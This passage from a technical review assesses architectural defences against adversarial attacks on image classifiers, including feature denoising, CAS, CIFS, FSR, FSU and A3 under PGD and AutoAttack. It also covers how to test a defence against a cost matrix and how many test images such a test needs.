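This gives 0.83 points for the network with blocks at 16/255 and 0.77 for the one without. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.83² + 0.77²), or 1.13 points. The observed gain of 1.2 points corresponds to 12 images, and its 95% confidence interval is about −1.0 to +3.4 points.

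At 4/255, the network with blocks did 0.8 points worse, a difference of eight images. The standard error is 2.2 points, and the interval runs from about −5.1 to +3.5. Neither test therefore shows whether the blocks help or hurt against an attacker who accepts any error, and a gain of three points is consistent with both results.

The real uncertainty may be smaller because both networks classified the same images, so it depends on how many images only one of them classified correctly. If both networks were right on the same 50 images at 16/255, the network with blocks would be right on 25 others and the plain network on 13. The standard error would then fall to about 0.6 points, and the gain would be close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Calculating this properly would require the results for each image.

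### The smaller budget

The missing gain at 4/255 has several possible explanations besides chance. Qin and colleagues built and trained these networks themselves and replaced ReLUs with softplus, a smoother function, so they may have lost some important detail of the original recipe. A perturbation a quarter as large also probably creates less noise in the feature maps, leaving the denoising blocks less to remove.

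The blocks also raised clean accuracy on these 1,000 images, by 2.7 points in the networks trained at 16/255 but by only 0.5 points in those trained at 4/255. This fits the idea that the blocks mainly help when adversarial training is very demanding and stop mattering when it is easier. The evidence is weak, though, because the standard error of each difference is about two points.

Another method gained far more at the smaller budget. Qin and colleagues proposed a training penalty that discourages the loss from curving sharply around each image. It is based on the largest gap between the real loss and a straight-line prediction from the gradient:

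γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

If γ is small, the gradient predicts the loss well throughout the perturbation budget, so gradient attacks work properly and gradient masking is less likely. The full penalty adds a term for the size of the predicted change, because a linear loss can still be steep.

At 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained this way reached 47.0% accuracy under the attack with no fixed target, 7.3 points (more than three standard errors) above the adversarially trained baseline. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7%. Training used two gradient steps per batch instead of 30 and took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. At 16/255, the method had no such advantage, reaching 6.1% under attack and only 51.2% on clean images.

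### Whether 16/255 is too large

Since all three methods stayed below 8% at 16/255, Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for the problem to make sense. They argue that adversarial perturbations should be imperceptible, but theirs were visible. Many attacked images seemed to have parts of other objects laid over them. In one example, the attack removed the kerb beside a bobsled and drew faint objects on the white background.

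If an attack can add part of another object to the image, the network is less clearly wrong to change its answer. Accuracy at a budget of 16/255 would then be a poor measure of any defence, including feature denoising, and accuracy at the competition's budget of 32/255 would be a worse one.

But people can still recognise an object after a visible change to the image. Qin and colleagues based their view on looking at attacked images and did not measure how often people would mislabel them. A real attacker may also not care whether a change is visible if nobody will look at the image before the classifier acts on it. The stronger reason to prefer a smaller budget is that when two networks are both wrong more than 92% of the time, very little accuracy is left to compare.

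### The best of eight models

Feature denoising did better in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which compared eight ImageNet models, seven with a defence and one without. The benchmark used 1,000 randomly chosen images and plotted accuracy against the size of the budget, because two defences can rank differently at different budgets. Under white-box attacks with no fixed target, the network with denoising blocks was clearly the most robust.

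This shows that the network was strong for its time, but not that the blocks were the reason, because the benchmark did not include the same ResNet-152 without them. Of the other seven models, five used Inception-v3 with either no defence or a defence that altered its input, a sixth used Inception-v3 with a different kind of adversarial training, and the seventh was ALP on a ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues say they knowingly included many defences that had already been broken, to see how those defences behaved under other kinds of attack.

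They interpret the result as evidence for PGD-based adversarial training. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that their plain ResNet-152 was already far ahead of ALP. The attacks were also milder than those of Qin and colleagues, who used 200 steps from each of 20 starting points. The iterative attacks here took only 20 steps.

The ranking changed when attackers could only query the network and see its output scores or final answers. Two defences that randomise the input then usually did best. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the random answers, which make it hard for such attacks to tell which changes to the input help. The advantage may be due more to the limits of these attacks than to a smaller number of adversarial examples, so it isn't strong evidence against the denoising network.

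### Later re-tests

The published network is also one of 55 ImageNet models that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) evaluated in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, using white-box attacks that included AutoAttack. The closest model to a baseline is a ResNet-152 that they trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps per batch, whereas the denoising network was trained with 16/255 and 30 steps. Any difference between the two therefore combines the effect of the denoising blocks with that of a budget four times as large. For example, accuracy on clean images was 65.4% for the denoising network and 72.4% for the ResNet-152.

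Liu and colleagues also tested these models on photographs with ordinary noise, blur and weather effects. The denoising network scored 17.5, their own adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 24.4, and a normally trained one scored 30.7 (higher is better). The difference in budget may explain why the denoising network did worst, but there is no sign that blocks designed to remove adversarial noise also protect against ordinary noise.

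Designers of newer components sometimes compare them with the denoising block. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, report that their module is more robust. They argue that earlier methods, including feature denoising, suppress disturbed features that still contain useful information. This criticism applies only partly to the denoising block, because its skip connection keeps the original features. More recently, Gonçalves and colleagues compared their module with seven earlier methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They describe the denoising block as related work but do not include it in that comparison.

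Nobody appears to have published AutoAttack results for the original ResNet-152 both with and without the blocks. The re-test by Qin and colleagues is the closest substitute, but it is too small to show whether the blocks help. A better test would use a budget of perhaps 4/255 or 8/255, where both networks should stay accurate enough for a difference to show. With all 50,000 validation images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a one-point gain. The test could use the published networks, so it would need no new training.

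## Later architectural defences and their results under AutoAttack

Xie and colleagues' denoising block averages features over positions in the image. Most of the modules in this section instead work on whole channels, suppressing or rescaling those an attack seems to exploit. Their designers usually add them to an adversarially trained network and report that accuracy under PGD rises by a few points. Under AutoAttack, the gain shrinks in nearly every case, and some modules lower accuracy.

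### Suppressing channels

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared how clean and attacked images activate the 512 channels near the output of a ResNet-18. In a normally trained network, attacked images produced larger activations that were spread more evenly across channels, so channels that rarely respond to clean images of a class became active much more often. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in activation size, but attacked images still activated many of the channels that matter little for the class.

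Their module, called CAS, adds a small auxiliary classifier to a layer. The classifier averages each channel over the image and computes class scores from the averages, using a learned weight M(k,c) for each channel k and class c. The module then multiplies every channel by its weight for a single class:

f̃ₖ = M(k,c) · fₖ

During training, c is the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so c is the class the auxiliary classifier predicts. If an attack makes that classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the module will promote the channels for "dog" and suppress the ones for "cat". The choice of class is also discrete and has no useful gradient, so the gradient of the final output doesn't show an attack how to change that choice.

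Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested this weakness directly. They put CAS modules at two layers of a ResNet-18 and ran PGD on a mixture of the final loss and the losses of the auxiliary classifiers. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps at 8/255:

| Target of the attack | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.5% |
| Final output and auxiliary classifiers equally | 52.9% |
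| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 47.1% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 45.3% |

The network's accuracy on clean images was 86.7%, so the first attack made it more accurate. The last attack lowered its accuracy below the 46.6% of the same network without CAS.

Bai and colleagues had attacked the auxiliary classifier too, but only alone or in a fixed mixture with the final output. In their own tests with TRADES, CAS raised the accuracy of the best checkpoint (the saved version of the network with the highest robust accuracy) by 4.2 points under 20-step PGD, 17.3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.1 under AutoAttack. They attribute the large Carlini–Wagner gain to wider margins between classes and take the AutoAttack results as confirmation that the improvement is real. I don't think the numbers support this. With MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified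 images, the CAS network kept 69.9% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 48.5% under AutoAttack, so the Carlini–Wagner attack had missed adversarial examples for more than a fifth of the test images.

CAS was also tested against two attacks that had defeated earlier defences. The first had reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 50.7% to 16.7%, and the second had reduced that of a defence that randomly drops features from 46.4% to 20.0%. CAS kept 53.2% accuracy under the first and 56.5% under the second, both higher than its 48.9% under ordinary PGD. But these attacks work by averaging over noisy or abruptly changing gradients, so they don't target the weak point of CAS, which is its auxiliary classifier.

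### Keeping the channels of the top two classes

Yan and colleagues designed their own module, CIFS, to depend less on a single prediction. A small *probe network* predicts the class from a layer's features. The module then computes each channel's *relevance*, g, which is how much the combined score of the top two classes would rise if all the channel's values increased slightly. It uses two classes because the true class often ranks second after an attack. The plain ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.6% of attacked images and in the top two for 71.7%.

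The simplest version converts relevance into a multiplier with a sigmoid:

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·g)), and the channel becomes m·z

With α = 10, a channel with a relevance of 0.5 keeps 99% of its value, one with zero relevance keeps half, and one with −0.5 keeps less than 1%. This weighting raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.6% to 49.9%. A softmax version, which favours the most relevant channels over other relevant ones, reached 51.2%. When the module used only the top class, accuracy was 47.2%, and any attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network.

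CIFS held up much better than CAS when the attack targeted its probes. Under 100-step PGD, the most damaging mixture left it with 48.7%, four points above the plain network. However, these figures come from the end of training, when the plain network had overfitted to its training attacks. The comparison looks very different at the best checkpoint:

| Network, under 100-step PGD | Checkpoint | Plain | With CIFS |
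|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Last | 44.7% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Best | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Last | 47.1% | 51.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Best | 54.2% | 52.0% |

Yan and colleagues argue that the last checkpoint is the reasonable one to compare, because networks trained for too long tend to overfit. This argument is weak because a designer can avoid overfitting by holding out some images and stopping training when robust accuracy on them starts to fall. CIFS seems to be mostly a remedy for overfitting, which early stopping addresses more simply.

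Changing the training method also did about as well as adding the CIFS module. A plain ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 48.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Combining TRADES with CIFS lowered this to 43.7%, so the gains from the two methods are not additive.

The class-level results are more interesting for a designer with a cost matrix. Accuracy on attacked cats, the weakest class, rose from 16.7% to 22.3%. But this was measured under 20-step PGD at the end of training, so the gain may shrink for the same reasons as the average gain.

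Yan and colleagues also ran a reduced version of AutoAttack, with one white-box and one black-box attack, on 2,000 images. CIFS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 44.0% to 46.2%, again at the last checkpoint. At this sample size, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

### Repairing features, and a wider re-test

Kim and colleagues designed their module, FSR, to repair disturbed features rather than suppress them. It uses a learned mask to separate a layer's features into robust and non-robust parts. A small additional network then recalibrates the non-robust part to recover any information that still helps identify the class, and the module recombines the two parts. FSR adds about 1.3 million weights to the original 11.2 million in a ResNet-18.

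Gonçalves and colleagues re-tested CAS, CIFS and FSR in 2026 with the original code and recommended settings. They used two networks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and three training methods, for a total of 18 combinations. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS did worse than the plain network in all 18. FSR did better than the plain network in 14, and its differences from the plain network across all 18 ranged from −1.8 to +1.6 points.

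The team that ran these re-tests has a competing module and may have tuned its own design more carefully than the others. Its tables also seem to contain a copying error, because two sets of WideResNet results for another method, RiFT, are identical to two decimal places in all seven columns, although the training methods differ. Still, a loss in every combination is hard to explain by chance, and Yan and colleagues had already found that CAS fails when the attack targets it.

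The table below lists results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including those for the two modules described next. The network is a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, except for FSU, which fine-tuned a network trained with MAIL-TRADES, a version of TRADES that weights images by how close they are to being misclassified.

| Module and test | Plain, 20-step PGD | Gain | Plain, AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
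| CAS, designers' test, best checkpoint | 52.0% | +2.4 | 46.6% | +0.8 |
| CAS, 2026 re-test | 49.1% | +0.9 | 44.3% | −0.9 |
| CIFS, designers' test, last checkpoint | 46.6% | +4.6 | 44.0% (reduced version) | +2.2 |
| CIFS, 2026 re-test | 49.1% | +2.2 | 44.3% | −0.6 |
| FSR, 2026 re-test | 49.1% | +2.3 | 44.3% | +1.6 |
| FSU, setting with the best AutoAttack result | 51.5% | +1.1 | 46.8% | +0.3 |
| FSU, setting with the best PGD result | 51.5% | +1.5 | 46.8% | −0.8 |
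| A3, designers' test | 49.1% | +9.5 | 44.3% | +3.0 |

### Resampling feature statistics

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, started from a different observation. For each image and channel, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the features. Attacks made these statistics more alike across images, which could make the images harder to tell apart. Their module, FSU, spreads the statistics out again with random noise:

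μ̂ = μ + α·e₁·S(μ) and σ̂ = σ + β·e₂·S(σ)

ẑ = σ̂ · (z − μ)/σ + μ̂

S(μ) and S(σ) measure how much the statistics vary across the current batch of images. e₁ and e₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and α and β set the amount of noise. The last line gives the features their new mean and standard deviation but keeps their pattern.

The proof that attacks narrow these statistics assumes that every attacked image is a weighted average of clean images. This is doubtful for images with thousands of pixel values. Most of them probably lie at the corners of the region that such averages fill, where a small step in most directions would leave it. The measured distributions still narrow under both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

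More seriously, restoring the spread doesn't restore the information. Suppose three images have channel means of 1, 2 and 3, and an attack moves them to 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Noise can make the spread as wide as before, but the mean at 1.5 is as likely to move up as down. The module also depends on the batch. A batch of one image has no variation between images, so S(μ) and S(σ) are zero and the module does nothing.

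The most striking results are for the Carlini–Wagner attack in the L2 norm. When Wang and colleagues added FSU to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks during both the attack and the prediction, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 0.5% to 83.7%, compared with 84.5% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, one network was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean images, a result they describe as worth investigating.

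A likely explanation is that this attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where fresh noise at prediction time can easily push the image back. The attack's confidence setting, which controls how far past the boundary it must go, was zero. An adaptive attacker would raise this setting and average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Without such a test, the 83.7% is very little evidence of robustness.

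FSU can also be used to fine-tune a network. In this version, the noise moves each statistic further in the direction in which the attack has already moved it, which amounts to training against a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues tried 15 settings. All of them improved accuracy under 20-step PGD, but under AutoAttack eight improved it slightly and seven made it worse. These are the results with β = 1:

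| Noise in the mean, α | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No FSU | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 47.1% |
| 0.3 | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| 0.7 | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| 0.9 | 52.3% | 45.4% |

Someone who chose α by its PGD result would pick 0.7 and end up with a less robust network than they started with.

Wang and colleagues call the improvement under AutoAttack "very limited". They suggest that FSU is weak against targeted attacks, which AutoAttack includes, because means and standard deviations lose the direction of a change in the features. Accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four components would help test this explanation. If they are right, FSU is particularly unsuitable for a defender with a cost matrix, because someone who wants a melanoma to pass as a mole will use a targeted attack.

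### Amplifying and attenuating activations

The 2026 module of Gonçalves and colleagues, called A3, has the largest gains in the table. It computes a mask m, with a value close to 0 or 1 for each channel, from the channel averages. It then adds up the absolute activations over all channels (s₁) and over the masked channels only (s₂), and computes

F = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

Scale = F for masked channels, and 1 − F for the others

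attenuated features = z · (1 − Scale)

amplified features = z · (1 + Scale)

If the total activation is 1,000 and the masked channels account for 100 of it, F is 0.67. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by about 0.33 and the others by about 0.67. Amplification multiplies the masked channels by 1.67 and the others by 1.33.

The network predicts from the attenuated features alone and uses the amplified ones only during training, as negative examples. A *ranking loss* penalises the network whenever the attenuated features of an attacked image give a higher cross-entropy loss than the amplified features. A *contrastive loss* pulls the attenuated scores for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified scores.

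A3 improved on the plain network under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points, and had the best result of any module in 16. So it keeps a gain, but a much smaller one than PGD suggests. The tests of its components show where the rest went. All of these are for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| Full A3 | 58.7% | 47.3% |
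| Trained with A3, module switched off for testing | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Simple on-off mask | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Module after the first block instead of the last | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| Ratio s₂/s₁ instead of the logarithms | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| Without the ranking loss | 51.4% | 45.4% |

The four versions between full A3 and the last row are within 0.6 points of full A3 under AutoAttack, but six to seven points behind it under PGD. Gonçalves and colleagues take the PGD differences as support for their design choices. The AutoAttack results suggest that most of these choices hardly matter, and that full A3 mainly makes PGD a worse attack.

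With the A3 module switched off after training, the network keeps 2.4 points of its 3.0-point gain under AutoAttack, so most of the benefit is in the trained weights. Removing the ranking loss lowers the result by 1.9 points. A3 therefore works more like a training method than a filter, and a designer could probably remove it after training.

PGD's loss is part of the problem. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the true class and its closest rival, cuts the gain from 9.5 points to 4.1. One possible reason is that attenuation makes the scores smaller. The cross-entropy gradient pushes up each wrong class's score in proportion to that class's probability. With wrong-class scores of 2, 0 and 0, the closest rival gets 79% of this push. If attenuation shrinks the scores to a third, the rival gets only 49%, and more of the push goes to classes that are unlikely to overtake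 the true one. Consistent with this, the network with A3 had an average confidence of 71% in its correct answers on clean images, compared with 84% for the plain network. An attack that rescales the scores first, as Yu and colleagues proposed, would test this explanation.

Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking themselves. Accuracy fell as they added steps or enlarged the budget, and the black-box part of AutoAttack was weaker than the white-box parts. These checks are sensible, but other defences have passed them and still failed against an adaptive attack. The mask formula also includes random noise. If the network draws new noise at test time, the standard version of AutoAttack is the wrong one, because it doesn't average over random choices. The natural next test is for someone outside the team to attack A3 using several losses, each wrong class as a target, and gradients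 averaged over many masks. I would treat the three points as provisional until they hold up in that test.

### Architecture compared with training, size and data

Three points under AutoAttack is a useful gain, but other changes to the same ResNet-18 do as much or more:

| Change | AutoAttack before | AutoAttack after |
|---|---|---|
| Train with TRADES | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Add A3 | 44.3% | 47.3% |
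| Use a larger network, WideResNet-34-10 | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Use the larger network and add A3 | 44.3% | 51.6% |
| Keep the best checkpoint instead of the last | 41.9% | 46.6% |

The last row comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained for longer, and the others from Gonçalves and colleagues. Choosing when to stop training added 4.7 points, more than any module in this section added on this network. This choice also makes the baselines hard to compare. Bai and colleagues' plain network at its best checkpoint scored only 0.7 points below Gonçalves and colleagues' network with A3.

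A3 needs much less computation than the larger network. It adds about 0.3 million weights and increases the computation for a prediction by less than half a percent, whereas the larger network has four times as many weights as the smaller one and needs twelve times as much computation. A3 also gained slightly more on the larger network than on the smaller one, so the two changes combine well. With TRADES, the gain on the ResNet-18 fell to 2.3 points, perhaps because both methods correct some of the same weaknesses.

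More training data probably matters more than any of these modules. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a large network that had been trained on a million generated images, and it reached 62.7% under AutoAttack at the same budget, 11 points above the best network in Gonçalves and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The networks also differed in size and training method, so the whole gap can't be attributed to data, but none of these modules improved accuracy by close to 11 points.

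### Why some gains last

A gain lasts if the module moves the network's decision boundaries further from the images, but not if it only makes a particular attack search badly. Both cases look the same under PGD. An evaluator can tell them apart by changing the attack's loss or aiming the attack at the module, and a large gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results is an early warning that the gain may not last. In the 2026 tests on CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet-18 scored 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The gap was 5.5 points with FSR, 6.6 with CAS, 7.7 with CIFS and 11.4 with A3.

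A module with a wide gap can still be useful, since A3 has both the widest gap and the best AutoAttack result. But a wide gap does mean that designers shouldn't use PGD to choose the settings. For FSU, doing so would lead to a harmful amount of noise. On the WideResNet, A3 scores 2.6 points higher under PGD in the last block than in the one before, but the two positions are within 0.1 points of each other under AutoAttack.

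## Testing a defence against a cost matrix

An architectural defence could raise robust accuracy by a few points while making the most harmful errors more common. To check for this, an evaluator needs a cost matrix, a matched baseline and a targeted attack on every high-cost pair of classes.

### A worked assessment

All the numbers in this example are invented. A clinic wants to know whether to add a denoising block to its skin-lesion classifier, and it has settled on these costs:

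| True class | Classified as mole | Classified as keratosis | Classified as melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Keratosis | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The clinic trains the network once with the block and once without, using the same data, training attack and rule for choosing a checkpoint. It tests both versions on the same 400 moles, 400 keratoses and 200 melanomas.

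For each image, the evaluator records the network's prediction before any attack, then runs a white-box attack through the whole network towards each wrong class in turn, starting with the most costly. If the attack makes the network classify a mole as melanoma, the evaluator moves on to the next image, because no other error on a mole costs more. Otherwise they try keratosis next. They record the most costly class that any attempt reached, even if that attempt was aimed at a different class. Robust cost would instead sum the costs of all the classes that the attack can reach.

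| True class | Costliest class reached | Cost per image | Images, without block | Images, with block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | None | 0 | 200 | 225 |
| Mole | Keratosis | 0.1 | 120 | 100 |
| Mole | Melanoma | 1 | 80 | 75 |
| Keratosis | None | 0 | 180 | 205 |
| Keratosis | Mole | 0.1 | 140 | 120 |
| Keratosis | Melanoma | 1 | 80 | 75 |
| Melanoma | None | 0 | 120 | 100 |
| Melanoma | Mole or keratosis | 10 | 80 | 100 |

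Adding the block raises robust accuracy from 50.0% to 53.0%, but it also raises the average cost by 19%, from 0.986 to 1.172. The block protects 50 more benign lesions and 20 fewer melanomas. Most of those 50 lesions could only have been mistaken for the other benign class, so protecting them saves just 14 units of cost, while the 20 melanomas add 200.

A filter could plausibly do this, because non-local means weakens rare patterns, which might include a small irregular patch that marks a lesion as malignant. Training may instead have moved the decision boundary so that the network classifies doubtful lesions as benign. To check, the clinic could choose the melanoma threshold that minimises each network's cost on held-out attacked images, then attack both networks again. If the difference between them disappears, the boundary was probably the cause.

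The clinic should adjust the thresholds anyway, because labelling every lesion a melanoma would cost only 0.80 per image, which is less than either network costs.

The result hardly depends on the cost of a missed melanoma. With this mix of images, the block raises the average cost whenever a missed melanoma costs more than 0.7, which is less than the cost of a false alarm. The mix matters more, because the block would lower the average cost if melanomas made up less than about 1.7% of the lesions. But an attacker who only wants to hide melanomas will attack only images of melanomas, and the block then raises the cost per attacked image from 4.0 to 5.0, however rare melanomas are.

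Real networks can also become more accurate on average without improving on their weakest class. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, trained two sizes of network with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a much larger WideResNet raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.2%, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 21.7% to 20.9%. That drop is only eight images and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the worst class improved.

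### How many images the test needs

Classes with high error costs often have few test images, which makes changes in their accuracy hard to measure. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so an accuracy near 50% on one class has a standard error of about 7 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own independent sample, the number of images per model is

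n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A gain from 50% to 53% takes roughly 4,400 images per model.

Testing both models on the same images needs fewer. An image that both classify correctly, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them. It also no longer matters if one sample happens to be harder than the other. Only the images on which exactly one model is right count, and if their share is d, the requirement becomes

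n = 7.85 · d / δ²

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) derives this as a slightly cautious bound. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides a realistic value of d. It compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. That gives d = 0.15, so detecting a three-point gain takes about 1,300 images. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would disagree on half the images, and the formula would give 4,400 again.

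How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on the models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 pairs of language models, the paired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paired test with 500 items has only about a 25% chance of detecting a real improvement, and one with 2,000 has nearly 80%. If the two models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 would be enough. A smaller gain can therefore be better evidence than a larger one. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain is better evidence than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the models behind the smaller gain disagreed much less often.

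Mania and colleagues used ordinary models and unaltered images. An attack builds perturbations against each network separately, so d could be quite different. A small pilot test is the best way to estimate it.

Suppose that in the clinic's test, 90 images are classified correctly under attack only with the block, and 60 only without it. The three-point gain in accuracy then has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 5.4 points. Suppose the corresponding numbers among the melanomas are 10 and 30. The block then adds 1.0 to the cost per melanoma, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.6. Treating the two sets of results as independent, instead of pairing them by image, would widen that interval to 0.03 to 1.97. More images of moles would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would barely improve the cost estimate, so the clinic should focus on collecting images of melanomas.

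With 15% disagreement, the smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 3.4 points for one CIFAR-10 class and 15 points for one ImageNet class. On ImageNet, an evaluator could pool classes whose errors do similar harm. Pooling 27 classes would provide 1,350 images.

Researchers often cut the test set instead, to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100. That leaves about 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100, so a per-class accuracy of 50% has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. The subset may be large enough to compare overall accuracy, but it is too small to judge one class whose errors are costly.

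The evaluator should also name the costly classes before looking at the results, because the lowest of many noisy scores will be low partly by chance. Shah and colleagues give an error bound for their certified robustness score that holds for all classes at once. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, every score is within 0.069 of its true value. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, the bound is 0.41, about a third of the maximum score of 1.25.

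These calculations don't account for the randomness of training. If retraining the same network changes its accuracy on melanomas by several percentage points, the clinic would have to train several copies of each version, because more test images wouldn't reduce that variation.

### Feature denoising under unequal costs

Hartnett and colleagues appear to have published the only test of feature denoising with a cost matrix. They took the ResNet-152 networks that Xie and colleagues had released with and without denoising blocks, and used their ImageNet matrix, in which labelling a sensitive class as insensitive costs 200. These are the results when each network predicts its most probable class:

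| Attack | Accuracy, without blocks | Accuracy, with blocks | Average cost, without blocks | Average cost, with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 65.3% | 7.73 | 7.22 |
| Random targets | 51.6% | 55.4% | 9.47 | 8.80 |
| Costly targets | 51.7% | 55.2% | 9.48 | 8.87 |
| Raising the expected cost | 55.0% | 58.7% | 12.03 | 11.68 |

The network with blocks had the lower cost in every row, but most of its advantage was already there on clean images. Random-target attacks added 1.58 to its cost and 1.74 to the plain network's. The attack on expected cost added 4.46 and 4.30 respectively, slightly more for the network with blocks. The blocks seem to have lowered the cost mainly by making the network more accurate in general.

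The attacks were also weak. Hartnett and colleagues built them in ten steps on a third network, the ResNeXt-101 from Xie and colleagues' competition entry, and transferred them to these two networks. Because the ResNeXt-101 also has denoising blocks, its perturbations may transfer better to the network with denoising blocks than to the one without, which would understate the benefit of denoising.

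The choice of costly classes further limits the test. Hartnett and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet labels before choosing the sensitive classes, to avoid grouping similar ones. With costs assigned at random, a network that makes fewer errors will usually have a lower cost. In medicine, the costly errors are often between classes that look alike, and this test can't show whether denoising helps there. Nobody appears to have published a white-box version of the test, or one with costs from a real application.

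The attacker's settings can matter as much as the defence. In white-box tests on the ResNeXt-101, Hartnett and colleagues attacked the expected cost of a network that chose the lowest-cost answer. They calibrated the probabilities by dividing the logits by 1.124. When only the attacker used calibrated probabilities, the average cost rose from 3.50 to 4.16. When the defender used them too, it fell to 3.39. An evaluator who attacks expected cost should therefore try several scalings of the logits.

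### A cost matrix inside adversarial training

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to build a defence around costs from the start. In *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, they choose one class to protect and assign a cost of 10 to any error into or out of it, and 1 to every other error. Their first method, CSA, trains on clean and PGD-attacked images and adds the expected cost to the ordinary loss:

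L(f(x), y) + Σₖ fₖ(x) · C(y,k)

Here fₖ(x) is the probability the network gives to class k. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the extra term for an image of the protected class is 10 × 0.3 = 3. For an image of any other class, it is between 0.3 and 3, depending on how much of the remaining probability goes to the protected class.

The second method, CSE, started from an observation about LeNet, a very small convolutional network. After adversarial training, most weights in its first convolutional layer were close to zero and a few were much larger, and CSA made this pattern stronger. Shen and colleagues argue that the pattern itself makes a network robust. CSE therefore leaves out adversarial training, keeps the cost term and adds a penalty meant to produce the pattern directly. For each convolutional weight w, it computes

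ρ = 1/(1 + exp(|w|)), with penalty −[ ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) ]

and averages the penalties. Shen and colleagues state that ρ approaches 1 as a weight approaches zero, which would make the penalty small there. In fact ρ is then 1/2, where the penalty is at its highest, 0.69. It falls to 0.58 for a weight of 1 and 0.04 for a weight of 5. The penalty therefore rewards large weights and never rewards small ones. Larger weights tend to increase the logits, which can mask the gradients that PGD needs.

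Shen and colleagues trained a separate LeNet to protect each class in turn and reported accuracy on that class only. These are the averages over the ten classes, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.9% | 53.8% | 16.4% | 0% |
| CSE | 65.6% | 60.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
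| CSA | 79.8% | 62.0% | 46.3% | 0% |
| CSE with adversarial training | 90.4% | 66.9% | 45.1% | 0% |

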